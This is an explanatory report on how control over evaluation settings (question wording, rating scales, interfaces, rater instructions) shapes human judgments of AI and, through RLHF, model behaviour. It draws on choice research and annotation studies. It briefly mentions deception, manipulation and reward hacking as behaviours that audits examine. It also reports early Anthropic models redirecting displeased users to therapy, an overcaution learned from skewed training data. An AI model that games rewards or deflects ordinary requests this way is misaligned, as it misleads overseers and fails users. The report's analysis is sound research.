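# Who controls the setting in which humans evaluate AI, and why it matters

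## What a human evaluation of AI consists of, and who sets each part

In a human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people judge how good a system's answers are, how dangerous its abilities are, or whether its developer's claims are true. Developers need these judgments to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Outsiders also need them to check the developers.

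Whenever a person evaluates an AI, someone has picked the examples, worded the question, built the screen and set the deadline, and often that someone is not the evaluator. Together, these choices make up the *evaluation setting*. Psychologists have long known that the way a choice is presented can change what people choose, so whoever controls the setting has some control over the verdict. How much control depends on the part of the setting, and for several parts there are few measurements.

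### Three kinds of judgment

In *preference labelling*, a rater (a person who labels, scores or compares AI outputs) reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record the reason for the choice.

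Developers buy human labels in bulk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, the company engages workers through data work platforms to choose the responses they prefer, evaluate safety and adversarially test the models. Public leaderboards such as Arena collect the same kind of preference judgments from visitors.

A *safety review* is a human decision, based on evidence about an AI system or its actions, to approve, restrict or stop it. OpenAI published the result of one in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. The company concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for these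 cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI thus wrote the threshold, ran evaluations and reached the verdict. The verdict obliged it to add stronger safeguards, so a company that controls the setting does not always reach the answer that suits it.

An *audit* is an outside examination of a developer's systems, claims or practices against stated criteria. Independence matters to the definition, so Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team examines its own product. In a current example, Transluce, an AI research organisation, agreed in November 2026 to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). They will examine how well evaluations designed at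 OpenAI capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task).

### The parts of a setting

Ten choices recur in all three kinds of judgment. The table shows which party usually makes each one, though two parties often share a choice.

| Part of the setting | Preference labelling | Safety review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Contractor recruits; developer sets the entry tests | Developer | Auditor picks its staff; developer invites it or the law requires it |
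| Which items | Developer or users supply prompts; the model writes the answers | Developer's testing teams and the outside testers it engages | Auditor and developer agree on the scope |
| Order | Developer, contractor or platform, through the software | Whoever drafts the internal report | Auditor, within the material it receives |
| Question | Developer or platform | Developer's framework, plus any legal duties | Auditor, regulator or standards body |
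| Scale | Developer or platform | Developer, through its risk thresholds | Auditor, regulator or standards body |
| Interface | Contractor, developer or platform | Developer | Developer, when the work is on site |
| Time | Developer and contractor, by contract | Developer's release schedule | Auditor and developer, by agreement |
| Background information | Developer | Developer | Developer, through the access it grants |
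| Help | Developer or contractor | Developer | Developer's staff; auditor's own tools |
| What the judge may report | Developer and contractor, by contract | Developer, above any legal minimum | Auditor and developer, by agreement |

The developer appears in most rows, but how much it controls differs from project to project. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as grounds for a soft rejection of a rater, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Even so,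 Anthropic's workers did not control the setting. They received a particular screen and, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an eight-point scale with no midpoint. A worker who found two answers equally good had to lean one way, whereas Arena's early screen had a button for a tie.

A contractor usually stands between the developer and the raters. Surge AI, one such firm, says it supplies the labelling interface while Anthropic's researchers design and launch the jobs. Lambert outlines a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer and seller agree on detailed instructions, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer discards much of the early work. Outsiders see little of this process; according to *Lecture 8*, Lambert's companion to the textbook, the instructions normally never leave the company. OpenAI released the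 InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

The model is also one of the parties, though it is easy to overlook. Lambert notes that developers want labels on answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, because it learns less from labels on other models' answers. The model being judged therefore writes most of what the rater reads, and determines its length, layout, tone and opening words. In a safety review, a model can also comment on the evidence. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section for Claude's own review of the alignment assessment.

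Regulators mostly influence evaluations indirectly. Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses several regimes, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that framework, it brings in outside evaluators and uses their input in its risk findings and launch decisions, but it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

For audits, the parties negotiate much of the setting in advance. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists seven matters to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Several of these match rows of the table. These arrangements already vary within a single company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside assessors, including Transluce, which has six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*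 (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

### How a label becomes behaviour

A skewed safety review produces one bad decision, but a skew in preference labels can affect everything a model writes because developers use the labels to train it. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Coyne outlines in four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a second model, the *reward model*, learns from these rankings to score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

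The link between rankings and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(rA − rB), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. To train the reward model, the developer searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can show only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the choices the formula predicts, so there is no absolute measure of quality that would make a suspicious score stand out.

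Suppose A and B are equally good, each worth 1.0, but the setting slightly favours A. For example, A might use bullet points, which the labelling screen displays clearly, while it runs B's paragraphs together. If this adds 0.2 to A's value for raters, the probability that they choose A is P = logistic(1.2 − 1.0) = logistic(0.2) ≈ 0.55. The reward model's training data contain the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not how the screen displayed the answers. The best fit to a 55–45 split is therefore a lead of ln(55/45) ≈ 0.2 for A. If bullet points win this way across many pairs, the reward model will score bullet points as quality.

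(A bonus that falls on answers at random, such as one for whichever answer the software happens to put on the left, has no feature of the text to attach itself to. It blurs the rewards but does not favour a style.)

The final step, training the model on the reward, can enlarge a small preference in the labels. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by τ, for drifting away from the original model. The exact optimum multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^(0.2/τ). With τ at 0.1, that is e², or about 7.4, so a model that originally produced A and B equally often would choose A 88% of the time, even though the labels favoured A by only 55 to 45. The 88% is an illustration, not a forecast, because real training stops short of the exact optimum and developers choose τ for their own purposes. But training generally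 pushes the model towards the answer the labels favour, and the cause is hard to find afterwards. Lambert observes that a single reward number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the rater's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison.

### Error that averages out, and error that does not

Raters get tired, misread and click the wrong button. If those mistakes are equally likely to favor either answer, adding more raters reduces their effect on the result. With 100 independent votes on two equally good answers, chance alone typically moves the result about 5 percentage points from 50%, compared with about half a point with 10,000 votes.

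The bonus of 0.2, by contrast, remains however many votes are collected in the same setting. With 100 votes, a 55% to 45% split could easily be due to chance, and a careful analyst would not report a winner. With 10,000 votes, the same split is ten standard errors from even, so the analyst would confidently report the wrong winner.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that averaging can be trusted to recover a signal when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, their views are stable, and the interface captures those views without distortion. They accept that many plain quality comparisons plausibly meet these conditions. Some ratings clearly do not. One PRISM rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

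Such inconsistency did not cancel out in PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

This is good evidence that inconsistency can lean in one direction, but weaker evidence about settings, because the comparison is between groups of people rather than versions of a screen or question. Part of the 13 points may also come from the scale itself, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would yield a better reward model. Still, the result undercuts the habit of treating all disagreement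 as noise that a larger sample will average out.

### Where a shift comes from

A 55–45 split looks the same in the data whatever produced it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

Some steering is deliberate, such as OpenAI's screening of the InstructGPT raters. OpenAI disclosed that screening, so a reader who dislikes it at least knows what to object to. Coyne worries more about a developer that presents its labels as the independent judgment of experts or the public while keeping the power to select, coach and overrule the raters. The raters then appear responsible for the model's behaviour, though the developer still holds most of the responsibility.

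An evaluation can be poorly designed through carelessness, without any motive. Raters for InstructGPT were instructed to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards, and he suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. His reading of the documents is plausible, but he did not test it with an experiment. Lambert describes the design of labelling screens as more art than science, with little study of how small changes to a screen affect what people do.

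The remaining source is training. If raters slightly prefer answers that are flattering or long, the reward model learns this preference and passes it on to the language model, even if no one intends it. Lambert cites both preferences as known biases in preference data, along with *prefix bias*, in which the first words of an answer influence the choice too much. Because developers collect the next round of labels on the newly trained model's answers, raters in that round read text that earlier ratings have already shaped. Honest staff and a neutral question do not stop this process, because the answers being judged contain the persuasive element.

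## How much presentation can move a judgment: evidence from research on choice

The 0.2 bonus for bullet points, which turned an even split into 55–45, was invented. Experiments on how people choose give some idea of realistic effect sizes, though most concern bets, medical programmes, savings or lunch rather than AI, and researchers disagree sharply about the size of the average effect. A person planning an evaluation still needs a starting guess, because it determines how many labels they must collect to detect the setting's effect on the result.

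### Changing the words, or the way of answering

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

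Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the sure gain attractive. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the sure loss unattractive.

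The same reversal appeared among university faculty and physicians, so expertise does not always prevent it. But 50 percentage points is a poor estimate of the effect of an ordinary change of wording. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, report that large registered replications in several fields typically find much smaller effects than the original studies did. When one project reran more than 100 studies of judgment and decision-making online, some effects were larger than the published ones, while others were mixed or went in the opposite direction.

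Tversky and Kahneman also ran a less famous experiment on grouping choices, which is useful to anyone laying out an evaluation. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, and the opposite pair by only 3%. When they added up each pair and offered the totals to 86 other people, all 86 chose the combination that almost nobody had picked, which is $10 better whether the gamble wins or loses. The first group had not done the addition themselves, though it was simple and the instructions encouraged it.

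How people give their answer can matter as much as how the question is worded. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. First, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

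Choosing between two bets resembles comparing two AI answers, and pricing each bet separately resembles scoring each answer alone. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, which favours long shots. People who compare two bets have no such obvious starting point.

Most of the students (83%) never made the opposite reversal, which careless answering would also have produced. Students reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed or were consistent, so asking how confident they were would not have exposed the problem. Asking them to explain their choices might not have helped either, given *choice blindness*, in which people defend a choice they never made. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Six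 still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency in interviews with 11 of the students, two refused to change any answer.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same preference reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to eliminate the reversals with a study designed around 13 possible flaws in the earlier work, including that psychologists had run it. The reversals persisted, but economists later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

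Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering a question, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than report one they already had. In one of his examples, 67% of people choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the one that saved more lives. If Slovic is right, there is no true preference behind either figure for an evaluator to find by removing bias from the question. The evaluator has to decide which way of asking suits the purpose and defend that decision.

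### The dispute over the average effect

*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged and presented to a person choosing among them. A *nudge* changes that arrangement while leaving every option open. Researchers often compare nudges using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies. The average effect, after a correction to the data, was d = 0.43. Small studies reported larger effects, a common sign of *publication bias*, which arises when studies that find nothing remain unpublished. They estimated the average would be 0.31 if this bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial.

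Three letters in the same journal disagreed. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) fitted several models of how publication bias might work. Some estimate how much a result's chance of publication depends on what it shows, and others track how reported effects shrink as studies become more precise. The researchers then averaged the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. The estimated effect fell to 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

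The title of that letter overstates what its table supports. For the overall effect of 0.04, the data hardly favoured either hypothesis, and for the estimate of 0.11 they favoured a real effect by about three to one. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect of information techniques (such as labels, rewording and social comparisons) or assistance techniques (such as reminders). The evidence on changes to the structure of a choice was inconclusive.

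The other letters also found signs of heavy bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the effects and found a sharp drop near zero, as if unfavourable results were missing. About 63% of the effects lay below the overall average.

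Obtaining every trial, published or not, is a better remedy for selective publication than any correction. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. When they asked academics and practitioners to predict the nudge units' results, most overestimated the effects, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right.

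The table converts these averages into votes between two equally good answers, using the logistic formula behind reward models. In that formula, a shift of d corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.81 × d. The two figures for DellaVigna and Linos are rougher because they depend on the average starting rates implied by their percentages.

| Estimate | d | An even split becomes |
|---|---|---|
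| Mertens and colleagues, defaults only | 0.62 | 75–25 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all techniques | 0.43 | 69–31 |
| Preregistered studies, cited in the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues | 0.23 | 60–40 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic trials | about 0.23 | 60–40 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise results | 0.11 | 55–45 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, nudge units | about 0.05 | 52–48 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 | 52–48 |

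Some critics reject averaging such effects at all. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked at food studies with extreme effects in the Mertens collection. In one, people ate more pasta when a cafeteria served them more (d = 3.08). In another, fewer people chose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed such dishes in a separate section (d = −0.24). The average of the two effects is 1.42, which is no help in predicting the effect of another menu.

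Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred near zero requires many unpublished negative ones. These may exist, but the data would look the same if most nudges did little and a few did a lot. The positive effects alone average 0.37 after adjustment for selection, with a range of uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.60. This supports the view that effects differ a great deal from one nudge to another, but it doesn't restore the original claim, because even a bell curve centred on zero has a positive half with a positive average.

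That variation matters more than the average to someone checking an AI evaluation. A government that sends reminder letters wants to raise attendance, so letters that lower it count against the policy. An evaluator wants to know whether presentation moves the verdict in either direction. If half of all layout changes shifted votes towards one answer and half shifted them equally far towards the other, the average effect would be zero, but every one of those evaluations would be skewed. Assuming severe publication bias, Szaszi and colleagues estimate that 95% of effects fall within about 1.00 of 0.08, though they add that uneven publication bias may account for much of the spread.

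### Why defaults are the main exception

A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Even sceptics tend to exempt defaults from their criticism. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people automatically. That comparison was not a randomised experiment, and it counts people who may never have thought about the question. But defaults are powerful because they work even when people haven't thought about the question or been persuaded. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports a similar pattern in research on healthy eating, where making healthy food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

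Even the effect of defaults varies across groups and studies. Szaszi and colleagues describe one experiment that found a significant effect in ten of 11 groups of participants, with effect sizes from about 0.2 to 0.9. In a meta-analysis of default studies, 17% of studies found no effect and 3.5% found a negative one. When one clinic mailed people a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment, attendance was 22% lower than among people who had to book their own.

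By analogy, defaults should matter most in AI evaluations where someone can leave a setting untouched, such as a slider that starts at 70 or a release that goes ahead unless a reviewer objects. A labelling task that requires clicking one of two answers has no default, so the large estimates for defaults are a poor guide to it.

### From choosing for oneself to judging an AI

Most participants in this research chose for themselves, whereas a rater usually judges unfamiliar text on behalf of a stranger, often with no firm view beforehand. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. This suggests that weak prior views make raters easier to sway, and that warning them about the layout may not protect them. Choosing for a stranger might also make people more detached and more willing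 to follow instructions, which would make them harder to sway. These predictions, like the others here, are inferences.

The nudge units' figures may understate how much presentation affects raters, because a letter works only if someone opens it and then acts on it, whereas a rater is already looking at the screen and must give an answer.

Presentation should shift judgments most when the options are close. The disease programmes had equal expected outcomes, and the bets in each pair had nearly equal ones. Once the better combination of gambles was obvious, everybody chose it. The logistic formula gives the same pattern. A bonus equivalent to d = 0.43 raises an answer's share of votes from 50% to 69%, but from 95% to only about 98%. When developers compare two answers from the same model, the contest will often be close.

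Presentation should also shift judgments more when people must trade off things that have no common unit. Slovic expects people to construct preferences when options are complex and unfamiliar, and names time pressure as another influence. A rater who has five minutes to choose between an accurate but blunt answer and a kinder, vaguer one is in much the same position as the people comparing lives with dollars.

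Experience may help raters less than one would hope. They get plenty of practice, but the markets that eliminated preference reversals also penalised inconsistency. Raters who hear only how often they agree with the developer's labels, as in the InstructGPT project, may learn the developer's preferences and remain just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic defended their participants' shortcuts as efficient in a world not designed to exploit them, but that defence is weaker for raters whose labels are used in RLHF.

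When answers are of similar quality, a reasonable first guess is that a modest change in layout or wording shifts the result by 2 to 10 percentage points. A preselected option, or a switch from comparing answers to scoring them, could shift it by 20 points or more. Where direct experiments on raters exist, such as those on the wording of AI rating questions, their results should replace these guesses. Until then, evaluators can use the guesses to decide how large a pilot must be. An evaluator needs about 1,600 independent labels per version of a setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, and about 10,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point shift. A pilot with 100 labels per version can reliably detect only shifts of around 20 points or more.

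## Writing the question, the instructions and the rating scale

Whoever sets up a labelling task writes the question, decides what else to tell the raters, and chooses how they may answer. Researchers have tested all three choices in experiments with people rating or training AI, so evaluators no longer have to rely only on analogies with bets and organ donation. But the experiments are small, and the most detailed one uses a driving game instead of chatbot answers.

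### What raters are asked

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how people answer the question "Which path do you prefer?" Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each move on an ordinary road subtracted a point, a coin added a point, reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50 and ended the trip. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, usually three moves long.

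"Prefer" can mean several things here. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. On Route A it drives directly away for three moves and picks up a coin on the third, for a total score of −2. On Route B it drives three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Route A is ahead on points so far, but its van needs eight more moves and can finish with 40 points at most, while the van on Route B can still finish with 45.

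A rater who follows the *partial return* model of preference adds up the points within each route and picks A. A rater who follows the *regret* model compares each decision with the best one available, and picks B because Route B wastes nothing while Route A wastes five points. The *change-in-expected-return* model adds the points scored to any change in the van's expected future score. It gives the same ranking as regret unless the game involves chance, in which case the two can differ. If the van enters a tunnel that was a good bet and lands on the sheep, the decision was still sound under the regret model, but the change-in-expected-return model counts the loss.

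Both models use the same logistic formula as reward models, but each applies it to a different quantity. If the points are not scaled, the partial return model predicts that 73% of raters will choose Route A, and the regret model predicts that fewer than 1% will.

A learning algorithm has to assume one of these models, and most assume partial return. Such an algorithm would treat a vote for Route B as evidence that coins are bad, because the two routes' points differ only by the coin. But when participants answered the neutral question, about 69% of their choices fitted regret and only about 54% fitted partial return.

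Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to close the gap by getting raters to follow a chosen model. In one experiment, they displayed each path's score or regret next to it, without telling raters to use the numbers. In another, they taught raters to calculate the figure, gave them practice with feedback, and told them that the path with the higher figure is always better. A third experiment changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage choices based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" choices based on regret. The table gives the share of choices that fitted the target model.

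| What the researchers changed | Target model | Raters (steered / control) | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained raters | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained raters, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
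| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changed only the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying a number moved choices by 20 points or more, while changing a few words moved them by about 10 points in one case and had no detectable effect in the others. In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to shift answers towards change in expected return, but by one statistical measure it shifted them towards regret instead.

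Training in regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different point values. The researchers suspect fatigue, since raters trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of untrained raters' choices were already consistent with regret.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The question experiment had nine people per group, and the significance tests treat their about 430 answers as separate observations. As a result, a quirk of one or two people can look like a reliable effect. The researchers also excluded 33 of that experiment's 60 participants for failing attention or comprehension checks. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so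 the groups may have differed in more than their training.

The researchers steer raters openly and consider this an improvement. They argue that people need some rule to turn what they value into a choice, and that the algorithm has to assume the same rule to interpret that choice correctly. Getting raters to use the rule the algorithm assumes doesn't change their values, since everyone in the experiment knew what a coin was worth. The results partly support this. In most comparisons, training simulated drivers on the steered labels produced near-perfect drivers more often than training them on the control labels.

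The main exception was raters trained in partial return, who followed it much more closely but whose labels produced poor drivers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the partial return model. Adding a point to every move doesn't change which of two routes with the same number of moves scores higher, so the label stays the same, but it can make driving around forever score higher than arriving. Raters can therefore conform to an algorithm's assumption without giving the algorithm the information it needs.

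The argument for steering is harder to apply to chatbots. The researchers could distinguish the rules raters used from what they valued because the researchers had taught everyone the values. Nobody has a points table for a good answer about grief or tax law, so a developer that trains its raters cannot easily tell whether it has changed their views or only how they express them. Even in the driving game, trained raters had reservations. Those taught to prefer the path with the higher score so far averaged 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed with that rule, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3 for theirs. Language-model training also mostly uses single answers, for which the three models make the same predictions. The researchers expect their methods to matter more for long conversations and tasks with many steps.

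### What raters are told

Raters also read instructions, which have varied a good deal. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers in 2019 gave raters written guidance and about 100 comparisons the researchers had made. A 2020 project on summaries aimed for text "as good as possible, according to our judgments". In 2022, DeepMind instead asked raters whether an answer broke a named rule, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. Two raters may disagree about what counts as a threat, but they know they are answering the same question.

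Anthropic's approach that year, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, had an unexpected result. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The company concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The data also contained few examples of good responses to harmful requests after the first turn of a conversation. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The original mix of data had taught the model a habit that perhaps no rater wanted, even if each label was sensible.

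Companies rarely release their current instructions, so the more recent examples come from research projects. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and tells them to ignore safety, so they don't have to weigh usefulness against danger in a single number. But the same instructions assign a score of 0 to responses "lacking depth and detailed content". A short, correct answer could therefore get the same score as an irrelevant one, and a reward model trained on these scores could learn to score longer answers higher even if the raters themselves didn't prefer them.

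Developers may also tell raters what their answers are for, which can change the answers. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Each person responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The people training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less but accepted higher offers about as often as the control group. Calculated from the reported statistics, the difference on the low offers is about d = 0.36, which is larger than the average in preregistered nudge studies.

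A second experiment produced the same change in people who knew that only others would face the AI, so personal gain cannot be the whole explanation. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train the AI.

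Participants may not have been trying to teach the AI fairness. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a university article about the research, quotes one of the team as saying people "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject bad offers. In the first experiment, only the training group saw a picture of a webcam on their screens, which may have made them feel watched. Participants also gave up little money by rejecting an offer. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

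Still, preference labelling has a similar ambiguity. A rater who knows that a label will train a model may judge how an AI should behave rather than which answer they like. A developer might reasonably want either judgment, but mixing them can mislead. For example, a developer might tell contractors about the training but not tell visitors to a public leaderboard, then treat any difference between the two groups as a difference in taste.

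### How raters may answer

The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets suggest that scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs could produce different winners.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 workers score answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of 500 comparisons. In most of these cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The winners were opposite in only 14.2% of all comparisons.

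Much of the rest may be ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured how often raters agree with each other, they gave half credit if only one side said "equal". By that method, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time, and a single worker agreed with the majority of three others in the pairwise format 62.7% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the formats were compared using groups of three, and two groups should agree more closely than a group and an individual. So the format probably has some effect, but far less than 59%.

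*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) removed one complication by having the same 33 graduate students use both formats on the same 720 pairs of answers. The students' verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either winner. The remaining 12% were outright reversals, close to the earlier result. When two different students both compared pairs, their verdicts matched 59% of the time, so switching the format changed the labels about as much as switching the person. Neither comparison shows how often people would contradict themselves if they repeated the task in the same format.

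Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise choices are more reliable, although developers often prefer them because they expect them to be. They also found that raters disagreed badly on mostly different items in the two formats, so an evaluator who discards "ambiguous" items is partly discarding items that are poorly suited to the chosen format.

The rating format can change which system wins, even if it changes few individual verdicts. Bansal and colleagues used labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to train one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the pairwise-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, that lead disappeared, with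 the pairwise-trained model gaining 4.3 points over the language model alone and the score-trained model gaining 5.0. Anyone who wanted to show that pairwise training was better could have reported only the pairwise evaluation.

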